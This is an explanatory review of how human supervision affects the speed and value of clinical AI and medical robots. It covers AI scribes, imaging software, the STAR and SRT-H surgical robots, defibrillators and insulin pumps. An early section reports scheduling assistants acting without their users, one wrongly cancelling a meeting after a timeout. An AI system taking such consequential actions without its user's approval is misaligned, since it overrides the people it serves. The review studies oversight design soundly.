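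Their approach can also weight mistakes by the harm they do. In the example above, spoiling a correct output does as much harm as missing an error. If it did only 20 units of harm, perhaps because it led to an unnecessary repeat scan, the gain would rise to 1.1 units and the check would be worth 2.2 hours of delay.

### When should the system stop waiting?

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, met this problem in software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group. At first, an assistant that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which the assistant decided by itself. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.

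In the model they developed in response, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus a penalty for waiting for it. The software should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected penalty for waiting any longer exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. A fixed time limit works well when the two decisions would be about equally good, but very badly when the person's would be much better.

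In this model, only the harm from further waiting matters, because nobody can recover the time already lost. The 1.4 hours in the example above are therefore a limit on the average delay, and a hospital shouldn't use them as a deadline for each case. Suppose delay does a steady 0.5 units of harm an hour and the reviewer is always, on average, one hour away. Whether the system has already waited ten minutes or three hours, waiting for her does another 0.5 units of harm on average and brings a benefit of 0.71 units. The system should stop waiting if the harm rises faster or the reviewer becomes less likely to answer, as may happen when a patient deteriorates or a shift ends.

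The assistants could also give a person more time to answer by postponing a meeting. Scerri and colleagues calculate that this helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a person who is very unlikely to answer won't do so even with more time, and one who is very likely to answer would have done so soon anyway. In medicine, a treatment that keeps the patient stable can likewise give the reviewer time to arrive. But postponing also causes problems, and one assistant put off a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

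### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule is based only on harm to health, but people also supervise machines so that someone can answer for the result. If a hospital releases outputs unchecked because the delay would do more harm, someone still has to take responsibility for that policy. Inagaki and Sheridan write that it may not be wise to hold a supervisor responsible merely because she had the authority to intervene, if she had no time to use it.

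The rule also leaves out the patient's dignity. A patient who learns that she won't get a treatment may want a person to have considered her case, even if that person would have agreed with the software. Under the rule, such a review is only a delay because it catches no errors. The rule also adds up harm across patients, so many short delays can outweigh one serious injury, even though the patients who wait are usually not the ones the check protects.

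Checking also produces information that the rule doesn't account for. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when software should pass cases to people, suggests that their answers could be used to retrain it. Those answers also show how often the software is wrong. The calculation above assumes that 2% of outputs are wrong, and a hospital that stopped checking would struggle to find out whether that was still true.

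## Does clinical AI still save time when a clinician checks its output?

Clinical AI often saves time even when a clinician checks everything it produces, but the savings tend to be small, and in some tasks checking takes as long as doing the work by hand. The best evidence is about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Two randomised trials and a very large observational study found that scribes save between zero and about 20 minutes a day. The evidence on AI for reading medical images is older and more mixed.

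### Reading images

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a 2024 systematic review and meta-analysis, covers 33 studies of how AI affected the time clinicians spent on their tasks. Clinicians worked faster with AI in 22 of the studies, but the difference was statistically significant in only 13. Eight studies found no time saving. In the other three, clinicians consulted the AI only after their normal reading, so using it necessarily added time.

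These counts combine very different measurements. Some researchers timed how long a clinician took to interpret an image. Others measured the time from the end of the scan to the final report, which includes waiting, and some timed whole procedures such as colonoscopies. In 17 studies the researchers didn't describe how they obtained their times. In one of the counted studies, Batra and colleagues examined triage software and found that mean reading time went from 26 minutes 30 seconds to 26 minutes 18 seconds. Such a small change is unsurprising, since triage software only reorders the reading list.

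Results can differ widely even for one kind of scan. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of AI for prostate MRI, reports that Giannini and colleagues found that reporting time fell from 170 seconds to 66 with AI. Sun and colleagues measured a fall from 423 seconds to 185, and in a later study from 250 to 130. But Labus and colleagues found almost no change (157 seconds and 150), and Mehralivand and colleagues found that reporting took slightly longer with AI, 4.66 minutes instead of 4.03. The reviewers considered the definitions of reporting time too inconsistent to combine the results. Reporting times without AI ranged from about two and a half minutes to seven, so the studies probably did not all measure the same task.

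Checking adds relatively more time when the original task is very quick. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, a 2022 study of health screening, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after radiologists began using AI. The increase remained after adjusting for differences between radiologists and types of finding. Reading took longer with AI when the film was normal, but slightly less time when it was abnormal. A radiologist can dismiss a normal film in seconds, so looking at the software's output as well is an extra step. However, the study compared the periods before and after radiologists began using AI, so other changes between those periods may have affected reading times.

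In a 2023 experiment, AI advice slowed radiologists down without making them more accurate on average. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their accuracy. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although both judgements came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

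### AI scribes

A physician must read, correct and sign an AI scribe's draft before it enters the record, so this is supervision in the loop. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to write notes for two months either with one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or in their usual way. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

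HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits*, a news article on the trial, reports that documentation time fell by an estimated 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe accounts for about 23 seconds of the saving. The saving per use may be larger, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, physicians saved roughly 30% on those notes. But they chose when to use it, and presumably chose visits that suited it.

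Afshar and colleagues (2025) found a bigger saving in a trial of another scribe, Abridge. The 66 practitioners started using it at different, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks and spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on documentation, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, rates the risk of bias as "some concerns" for this trial and low for the trial by Lukac and colleagues.

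The largest study falls between the two. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 got access to an AI scribe. It compared changes in the adopters' time with changes in their colleagues' time over the same months. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of about 10%. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but only about a third of adopters used it that much.

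These clinicians were not randomly assigned, and most had opted in. Much of the estimated saving also comes from a rise in documentation time among clinicians who did not adopt the scribes. In the unadjusted figures, adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes per eight scheduled hours, while that of the other clinicians rose by about seven. The estimate is right if documentation was growing everywhere and the scribes held it back, but too high if something increased it only for the other clinicians. The trends before adoption were mostly similar in the two groups, which favours the first explanation.

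Estimated time savings can also shrink when a study includes a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study without one, in which 19 frequent users saved 1.8 minutes per visit. It also describes a group of 3,442 physicians whose note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit with a scribe. Note time for non-users in the same setting fell from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the reduction was 12 seconds greater with a scribe.

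*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a more favourable average. It pooled 17 studies in which clinicians reviewed and edited AI drafts, most of them from AI scribes, and found that documentation time fell by 0.72 standard deviations, conventionally a moderate effect. None of the studies was a randomised trial, their results varied enormously, and the pattern of results suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may be missing. Studies with a control group showed the same average saving as those without, so a lack of controls can't fully explain why this result is more favourable than those of the trials.

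The time saved also depends on who wrote the notes before. Morey and colleagues (2025), whose pilot appears in the emergency medicine review, compared an AI scribe with human scribes in one emergency department. Physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with the AI and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI may therefore save on wages but give its physicians more work.

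### Felt savings and measured savings

Physicians are often sure that an AI scribe saves them time. Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues (2026) tested this belief against computer logs at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*. They studied 310 physicians who had chosen to use a scribe. Of the 252 who answered a survey about three months after they started, 86.5% said the scribe reduced the time they spent on documentation.

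Logged time fell on average from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but there was no clear statistical association between the change physicians perceived and the change in their logs. A physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 42.5% for one whose time had fallen by 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

This study gives good reason to distrust a physician's impression of her own time saving, but it can't show that physicians as a group exaggerate. The survey offered five answers, from "significantly increases time" to "significantly decreases time", and an answer such as "somewhat decreases" gives no amount to compare with the measured saving. HealthManagement (2026), in a brief on the hidden work that AI creates, therefore goes a little too far when it cites the study as confirmation that clinicians perceive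 larger savings than the measurements support.

Another study comes closer to a comparison in minutes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) reports a logged saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside the clinic. The logged figure covers only frequent users, the survey covers everyone, and the two measure different things. The researchers interpret the gap cautiously.

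One likely reason for such gaps is that a scribe makes the work less tiring. The physician no longer has to remember the conversation or write the note from scratch. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians with DAX reported a task load about 40 points lower than the control group on a scale from 0 to 400, although DAX had saved them no measurable time. That relief is valuable, but a manager who books more patients because physicians say AI saves time may be adding work without any extra time to do it.

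### Letters and messages

In a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital, Takayama, Sado and colleagues directly timed physicians checking AI drafts (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026). Seventeen physicians completed a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch with a matching template. The software recorded how long each document took.

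With AI drafts, physicians took 59 seconds less to write summaries but 53 seconds more to write referrals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few physicians the true effects could be quite different. If these figures are right, a physician who writes both documents for a patient would save about six seconds. Takayama and colleagues suggest that summaries are standardised enough to fit a fixed template, while referrals vary more and physicians want to rewrite them in their own way. Referrals also left less time to save, since they took about three minutes by hand, compared with more than seven for summaries. The physicians always wrote the summary first, so they already knew the case when they started the referral.

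Checking the drafts did improve them. Ophthalmologists who didn't know how each document had been written gave the unedited AI referrals an average of 5.3 out of 10, the ones written without AI 6.8 and the edited AI drafts 8.0. For summaries, the scores were 6.0, 6.9 and 7.8. The AI therefore helped physicians write better referrals, even though it didn't save them time on those. However, only one specialist rated each case, and the hospital's own department had helped develop the software.

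AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have a similarly poor record of saving time. The one study that met Zhao and colleagues' criteria, by Garcia and colleagues (2024), covered 162 clinicians at an American academic centre and found no significant change in the time they spent replying. In another American health system, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with AI drafts spent about a fifth longer reading, wrote replies about 18% longer and took no less time to reply. The longer replies may please patients, but they also give physicians more text to check.

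Some AI drafts save no time because the message needs no reply. In a pilot by Mandal and colleagues (2025), HealthManagement reports, the AI drafted replies to about 80% of the messages that clinicians did not answer. A clinician without the AI would have spent no time writing replies to these messages, but with it she may spend time reading the drafts.

### When approval is the slow step

*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make checking as quick as possible. The system drafts reports on how well patients with chronic diseases are keeping to their treatment. It organizes medication lists, readings from home devices and a short dialogue with the patient under what happened, why it matters and what to do next. The physician can review the report and edit any sentence on a single page.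 A chart beside each passage shows the data behind it, so she can check a claim about blood pressure without opening another screen. Nothing goes to the patient until she approves it.

Three physicians reported no average saving in time and effort when they reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports in a pilot, although writing such a report by hand usually takes them at least 15 minutes. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant the same as their normal practice. One physician rated it exactly equal to writing by hand, one worse and one slightly better. On the same scale, they rated the quality of the drafts at 4.86. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, and found one minor problem and no serious ones.

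Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physician is responsible for every sentence, so she has to verify each one, however rarely the AI is wrong. The drafts needed few corrections, but she could only find that out by checking them. The physicians apparently checked the drafts seriously rather than approving them perfunctorily, and this took up whatever time the AI had saved.

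The pilot is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Nobody timed the reviews, so the claim that they took as long as writing rests on a questionnaire, and the San Francisco study gives reason to doubt physicians' impressions of time. Fourteen of the 24 cases were urgent, which would make anyone careful. The pilot also had no comparison group of physicians with less responsibility for the result, so it can't show that responsibility slowed the participants down. They may have been slow because they were new to the system. Responsibility is still a plausible explanation, and the timed Kyoto referral experiment also showed that editing a draft need not be faster than writing one.

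### Why the results differ

A simple formula accounts for much of the variation. Let m be the time a clinician takes to do a task by hand, v the time she takes to check an AI draft, p the share of drafts that need correcting, and r the time a correction takes. Then

time saved per case = m − (v + p × r)

Writing a Kyoto summary took roughly 446 seconds without AI, while checking and correcting an AI draft took roughly 387 on average. For referrals, the times were about 170 and 223 seconds, so using AI was slower. Better software reduces how often drafts need correcting, and perhaps how long each correction takes, but a clinician who checks everything still spends time checking every case. If checking takes as long as doing the task without AI, even a perfect AI saves no time. Zhang and colleagues believe this happened in their pilot.

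When AI adds a task and removes none, m disappears from the formula and only the added time is left. This happens when a radiologist reads a film as before and then looks at the software's output. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an opinion article on decision support in hospitals, describes a doctor in the same position. When the system flags a patient as high risk, she has to look up the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if she already knew how ill the patient was. The alert may still be worthwhile if it catches a deterioration she had missed, but it can't save her time on the patients she had judged correctly.

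Some outputs are much easier to verify than others. A physician who reads an AI scribe's note straight after the visit can check it against her memory. This may be why scribes do better than other drafting tools. If so, the advantage should shrink when she leaves her notes until the evening. To check a discharge summary, she has to go back through several days of records. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because she can find a missing allergy only by going through the sources herself.

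Errors are also common enough to justify checking. Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the same kind of recorded visits, and the human notes were better on every measure. One physician quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* planned to keep using the software but complained that it couldn't produce a final note fit for closing the visit and billing, while another saved 15 minutes a day.

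Finally, measures of documentation time can miss some of the work. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a qualitative study of 17 family physicians, found that they began to speak for the scribe as well as for the patient during visits. Any extra talking lengthens the visit, but a log of time spent in notes won't record it. Rotenstein and colleagues found that documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes but total time in the record system fell by only 13.4, so part of the saving apparently went into other work in the system. They mention checking documentation for accuracy, answering patients' messages and reviewing test results as possibilities, but they didn't measure them.

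Measurements that start when the radiologist opens the file exclude waiting time, so they can overstate or understate the time AI saves. They leave out the hour a draft spent in her list. They also leave out the shorter wait for later patients when she finishes a little sooner, a benefit that can be large if she is nearly overloaded, as in the queue example above.

### From minutes saved to patients seen

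A clinic that saves time on each case may still treat few extra patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians who adopted an AI scribe had 0.49 more visits a week than expected without one, an increase of 1.7%. Those who used it in at least half of their visits had about one more a week. In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell by about 1.5 among adopters and 1.8 among the others, so the gain was mostly a smaller decline. The clinics earned an estimated $167 more per adopter per month, before paying for the software.

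Groups of clinicians that saved similar amounts of time added very different numbers of visits. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants spent about 28 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours and delivered 1.94 more visits a week. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes but delivered only 0.18 more visits a week, which is compatible with no change. Clinicians in the medical specialties saved only 12.5 minutes but delivered 0.67 more visits a week. Primary care clinicians may already have had full schedules, or may have used the time for something else.

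An appointment needs an uninterrupted block of time, but an AI scribe saves only small amounts of time at scattered points in the day. None of the five health systems required adopters to book more patients. Work outside scheduled hours fell by about three minutes, which was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether adopters went home earlier. HealthManagement takes this as a sign that checking the scribe's output absorbed much of the saving. It may have, but the physicians could equally have spent the time on messages or on the patients they were seeing.

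A health system could require physicians to take the extra appointments. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that this could cancel the gain in well-being, particularly if the physicians who feel relieved are not the ones who save time. It would also pressure physicians to read the drafts less carefully, because that is the easiest way to find time for another patient.

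## How does supervision affect the speed of surgical and other medical robots?

Surgical robots that carry out part of an operation under supervision have so far worked more slowly than surgeons. In the best-documented experiments, planning and supervision account for much of the difference, but the robot would have been slower even without them. Timing only the pauses in which a supervisor approves or corrects something can underestimate her effect on speed, because the robot's operators may also keep it slow throughout so that she has time to stop it.

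Some surgical robots are slow for reasons unrelated to autonomy. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a recent review, most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, and a surgeon steers every movement. *Surgeon task load, ergonomics, and clinical outcomes*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials of groin hernia repair, found that operations with such robots took about 17 minutes longer than ordinary keyhole surgery. Results varied so much between trials that this average is compatible with no difference, but excluding one outlying trial raises it to 25 minutes and makes the difference clear. In *Microsurgical robotic system enables the performance of microvascular anastomoses*, an animal trial, surgeons took 20 minutes to join a vein with a robot they steered and 13 minutes by hand. Comparing an autonomous robot with a surgeon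 working by hand therefore can't show by itself how much time supervision adds.

### The surgeon's job at each level

In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed the six-level scale of autonomy that is usually used for medical robots. Ficuciello and colleagues work out what meaningful human control requires of the surgeon at levels 0 to 3.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
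| 0 | Reproduces her movements, scaled down and without the tremor | Steers throughout |
| 1 | Guides her movements or resists them | Steers, and overrides the robot when its correction is wrong |
| 2 | Performs a task that she has chosen | Watches hands-free and steps in if needed |
| 3 | Also works out how to perform the task | Chooses or approves the strategy, then watches |
| 4 | Performs a whole procedure | Supervises |
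| 5 | Performs a whole procedure | Nothing |

At level 0, supervision takes no extra time because the surgeon operates by steering the robot and sees directly whether the instrument did what she intended. At level 1, the software keeps an instrument on a path or out of a forbidden region, and she loses time mainly when she disagrees with those limits.

Level 2 is the first level at which the surgeon hands the work over to the robot. Ficuciello and colleagues call her control at this level discrete, meaning that she checks the robot at intervals and intervenes only when something is wrong. She can check less often when a robot mills bone than when it stitches intestine, because bone keeps its shape and an accurate plan made before the operation stays accurate during it. ROBODOC, a robot for hip replacement, mills a cavity in the thigh bone according to a plan that the surgeon prepares from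 a CT scan. Ficuciello and colleagues describe a comparison of 78 hip replacements in which no thigh bone broke during surgery in the robot's group, and the implants fitted better on X-ray than when surgeons shaped the bone by hand.

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews two ends of intestine together and adjusts its plan as the tissue moves. The surgeon has to judge both the stitches and the adjustments, while a surgeon supervising a robot that mills bone has no such adjustments to judge. Both robots work at level 2 autonomy, but STAR can work for much less time without the surgeon's attention. Olsen and Goodrich call this period "neglect time" in their formula for supervising several robots.

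At level 3, how much supervision slows a procedure depends heavily on when the surgeon gives her approval. CyberKnife, which treats tumours with radiation, generates a treatment plan that she must review. It treats tissue enclosed in bone, so she can review the plan before treatment starts, which takes up her time but doesn't lengthen the procedure. STAR operates on soft tissue, so it has to plan during the operation, when it can see where the intestine lies. It then waits for approval while the patient is under anaesthetic.

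Ficuciello and colleagues place STAR at autonomy level 2 for its stitching and level 3 for its planning. The level describes what a robot does at a given moment, so a single level for the whole robot is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs.

### STAR against surgeons

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* reported the first operations with STAR on living animals in 2016. The robot joined the intestines of four pigs in open surgery. Its fastest operation took 35 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for a surgeon working by hand, according to *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, a press release from Children's National, the hospital that developed STAR. The slowest took 57 minutes, according to R&D World's *Paging Dr Robot Autonomy in Computerized Surgery*. The press release notes that keyhole operations of this kind usually take 30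 to 90 minutes in patients, but that comparison favors the robot because it worked on an open abdomen.

One of the researchers told the BBC that supervisors had to adjust the robot's actions about 40% of the time in the live animals. Supervisors also had to watch every sub-step of each stitch. But the robot spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did, and its joins withstood higher pressure before they leaked.

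Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, moved STAR to keyhole surgery and reduced the supervisor's role. The robot waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, scans the tissue and proposes two plans, and the operator picks one. The robot places a stitch, waits for an assistant to clear the loose thread, tightens the stitch and scans again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres, the robot prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and repeats the stitch.

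The researchers first compared the robot with four surgeons on artificial intestine that moved as if the patient were breathing. They pulled the intestine out of shape three times during each test. The robot then operated on four live pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand with keyhole instruments.

| Experiment | Surgeon's time | STAR's time | STAR's stitches that needed no correction |
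|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, live pigs, open surgery | 8 minutes | 35–57 minutes | 58% |
| 2022, artificial intestine | 32 minutes with a steered robot, 51 by hand | 55 minutes | 83% |
| 2022, live pigs, keyhole surgery | 26 minutes | 62 minutes | 66% |

On the artificial intestine, planning and supervision took about 20 of STAR's 55 minutes. Without them, STAR would have needed about 36 minutes, so planning and supervision account for most of the time gap between STAR and surgeons who steered a da Vinci robot. The surgeons also put in more stitches in their time, about 35 per join compared with about 24 for STAR.

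In the live pigs, supervision took 10.2 minutes per operation, planning took 8.5 and cautious rotation of the tool took about one minute. Saeidi and colleagues call these the main reasons why the robot was slower than the surgeon, but they add up to about 20 minutes of the 36-minute difference. Much of the rest presumably comes from the low speed limits that the researchers set to protect the tissue. Planning time includes moving the camera, scanning and calculating, so not all of it is human time.

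So supervision in the narrow sense explains a little over a quarter of the delay in the pigs. If the supervisor had needed no time at all, the robot would still have taken about 52 minutes, twice as long as the surgeon. There is some good news in this for supporters of supervised robots. The same 10 minutes of supervision would fit within the surgeon's 26, provided the robot could do its own share in 15. (With one surgeon and one pig on the other side of the comparison, these figures are only rough.)

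Operating on pigs also required more supervision than operating on the artificial intestine. The researchers added human checks for safety, including approval before the robot fired the needle, and the operator corrected 29 of 86 stitches, about a third. Edema, leaking gas and differences in the animals' size made the stitching harder. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review, describes STAR as needing "only human approval of the plan", which understates the supervision in these operations.

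Surgeons also make corrections. The surgeon who operated on the fifth pig repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, and surgeons sewing artificial intestine by hand repositioned it about once per stitch. STAR's corrections take longer because someone has to notice the problem, interrupt the robot, enter a new position and restart it, while a surgeon holding the needle can just try again.

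STAR's times on artificial intestine were also much more predictable, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, compared with 33 for surgeons working by hand. A hospital could plan its operating list around a slow robot that always takes about 55 minutes, but five tests are too few to rely on.

### Slow enough to stop

The robot SRT-H provides the clearest sign that supervision can slow a robot even when no one intervenes. It performs the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal on da Vinci hardware, and it learned the steps from recordings of people steering the same machine. One program gives the next instruction in ordinary words, and another turns it into movement. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It completed all eight procedures without human intervention and corrected itself about six times per procedure, according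 to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*.

It was also about 41% slower than the one expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, gave one reason in an interview with Science Friday: "We ran it quite slow so we can intervene if something happens." Supervision therefore accounts for some unknown part of the 41%, which a count of interventions would miss because the supervisor never had to intervene.

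This is the tradeoff that Olsen and Goodrich describe, in which a slower robot is easier to supervise but gets less done. It may well be worth making, because SRT-H succeeded 8 times out of 8 but could still fail quite often in a larger group, and small risks add up over a long operation. If each of its 17 steps succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one operation in six would still go wrong. The researchers accept this on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), where they argue that people must be able to step in easily, for instance by telling the robot in words what to change.

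The robot worked "without human intervention" in the sense that no surgeon approved or corrected anything it did. It still paused for staff to load new clips and swap its tools, work that a surgical nurse normally does.

A later experiment tested a learned program in living animals, with a surgeon supervising much more closely. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting position and handed over control. She pressed keys to tell the program which phase of the operation it was in, and she could take over at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before it reached the tissue.

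In the three successful operations, the program took over from the surgeon for only 34, 17 and 15 seconds. She prepared each handover and watched while the program worked, so supervision was probably the larger part of the job here. The robot ran its electric cutting tool for only 3 to 5 seconds each time. If a surgeon needs two seconds to notice that the tool is in the wrong place and stop it, much of the cut is already made. The time condition is therefore hard to meet once the cut begins, and the check before handover matters more than supervision during the cut.

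In other cases, the robot itself is slow. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) describes a robot that moves the surgical camera when the surgeon asks it to. In tests on models of the body, the robot took 7.4 seconds to show an overview of the scene, almost as fast as a human expert, who took 6.9. Levelling the picture took it 36 seconds, against 10 for the expert, and it succeeded in only half of its attempts. This delay does not come from an approval step, so removing the supervisor would not shorten it.

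### Supervising from a distance

A surgeon operating from another building or country has to wait for her command to reach the robot and for the picture to come back, so when she corrects a moving instrument, she is responding to a position it has already left. If the round trip takes half a second, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres a second travels 5 millimetres before she sees her command take effect. That is more than the 3 to 4 millimetre corrections that STAR's operators typically made.

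The surgeon can avoid this by moving more slowly, or by making one short movement at a time and waiting for the picture to catch up. With 200 such movements in an operation, a half-second delay adds at least 100 seconds. It adds more if she overshoots, because she has to wait again after each correction.

More autonomy should make an operation less sensitive to signal delay. If the robot tracks the tissue itself and the surgeon only approves each stitch, 24 approvals add 12 seconds in this example. But in an emergency, the robot keeps moving after she presses stop until the signal arrives, which adds to the time she took to notice the danger. A remote robot therefore needs either a lower speed or a safety mechanism that acts without waiting for her signal, like the joint limit that stopped the arm during the fourth rabbit's operation.

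### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

A supervisor has minutes to consider a surgical plan, but a defibrillator has to act much sooner, because a patient in cardiac arrest is less likely to survive the longer the shock is delayed. A semi-automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm, advises a shock and waits for the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic one gives a spoken warning and then delivers the shock by itself.

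A rescuer who must press a defibrillator's shock button is in the loop, but she usually can't check the machine's reading of the heart. She can check whether anyone is touching the patient, which the machine may not be able to detect. This takes only a glance, so the button can be useful without adding much delay. If she is frightened or doesn't understand the instruction, the delay grows without benefiting the patient. A fully automatic device avoids the delay from her hesitation, but it also removes her last chance to hold back the shock if someone is still touching the patient.

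An implanted defibrillator gives shocks without waiting for a person's approval, because the patient may be alone and may lose consciousness within seconds. Requiring approval would often mean no treatment. The device can misread a heart rhythm and give a painful, unnecessary shock. Doctors exercise control beforehand, when they choose the patient and program the settings, and again when they read the device's records.

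Insulin pumps show that human involvement can make an automated system faster. Many automated pumps for diabetes read a glucose sensor and adjust the background dose themselves, but need the user to announce meals. Insulin delivered under the skin works slowly, so food can raise blood glucose before the insulin takes effect. If a user announces her lunch before eating, the pump can start dosing for it before her glucose rises. A fully automatic pump doses later because it has to wait until the sensor shows the rise.

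Announcing meals is a burden several times a day, and people forget. A user who announces a large meal and then eats little may also get too much insulin, and dangerously low blood sugar as a result. A fully automatic pump avoids both problems, but glucose rises higher after meals. The user's role is to supply a fact about the near future that the pump's sensor can't measure, rather than to review the pump's output. Removing that role saves her trouble but makes the treatment slower.

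### Who does the work?

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article mostly by surgeons and engineers in London, predicts that more autonomous robots will change people's jobs rather than reduce the number of people needed. Surgeons would supervise, coordinate and make the high-level decisions. Scrub nurses, who now hand over the instruments, would supervise the robots that assist, and circulating nurses would coordinate robots that carry supplies. Hospitals would also need people they rarely employ today, such as clinical data scientists and engineers who fit the robots into the work of the operating theatre, and would have to recruit them or retrain existing staff.

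This is a forecast, and the article does not measure how many hours any of it would take. The limited evidence from the experiments fits the forecast. STAR waited for an assistant after every stitch, and SRT-H waited for someone to load its clips. Both robots took over the surgeon's hand movements but left much of the support work to people.

Camera control is the best test so far of whether handing a task to a robot saves the surgeon time, because the surgeon can keep operating while the robot moves the camera. In *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, ten surgeons used a da Vinci robot to build a new bladder from animal tissue, once moving the camera themselves and once with the camera following automatically. The average time hardly changed, from 34 minutes to 33. Residents and fellows finished nearly two minutes sooner with the automatic camera, while senior surgeons took almost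 three minutes longer. With so few people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but experts who already move the camera without thinking plausibly gain little from a robot that moves it differently.

Automatic cameras may still be worth having. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes live operations in which a robot gave a better view than a human camera assistant, and participants reported a lower workload. The robot might also free the assistant for other work, if the hospital doesn't need the assistant to watch it.

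Supervised surgical robots help hospitals treat more patients only if they free surgeons' time. The London article cites an estimated worldwide shortfall of about 143 million operations a year, and trained surgeons are hard to replace. When STAR operated on a live pig, it occupied its supervisor for an hour to make a join that a surgeon could have finished in 26 minutes. If that supervisor has to be a surgeon, the hospital performs fewer operations with the robot than without it. The hospital can perform more only if someone with less training can supervise competently, or if the robot needs so little attention that one surgeon can supervise several robots.

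## What happens to control when supervisors are short of time?

A hurried supervisor can sign off on every output and still have very little control. In experiments, clinicians often abandon correct judgements when an AI system gives a different answer, even without time pressure. Time pressure seems to make them rely on the system more, though few experiments have tested this directly. Making them stop and think first has helped in some experiments but not in others.

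### Triage with too few beds

Van der Waa and colleagues put health professionals under time pressure in a simulated pandemic. Each participant worked with a software agent to decide whether patients went to intensive care, a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited, so a slow decision could harm them as much as a wrong one.

Participants triaged 16 patients alone and then tried three ways of working with the agent. In the advice design, the agent recommended a place for each patient and participants made every decision. In the shared design, the agent handled the routine patients and left participants the moral dilemmas, such as two equally ill patients and one bed. Participants could change who handled each patient. In the autonomous design, the agent decided everything after a fixed wait. Participants could watch and ask for explanations but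 couldn't overrule it.

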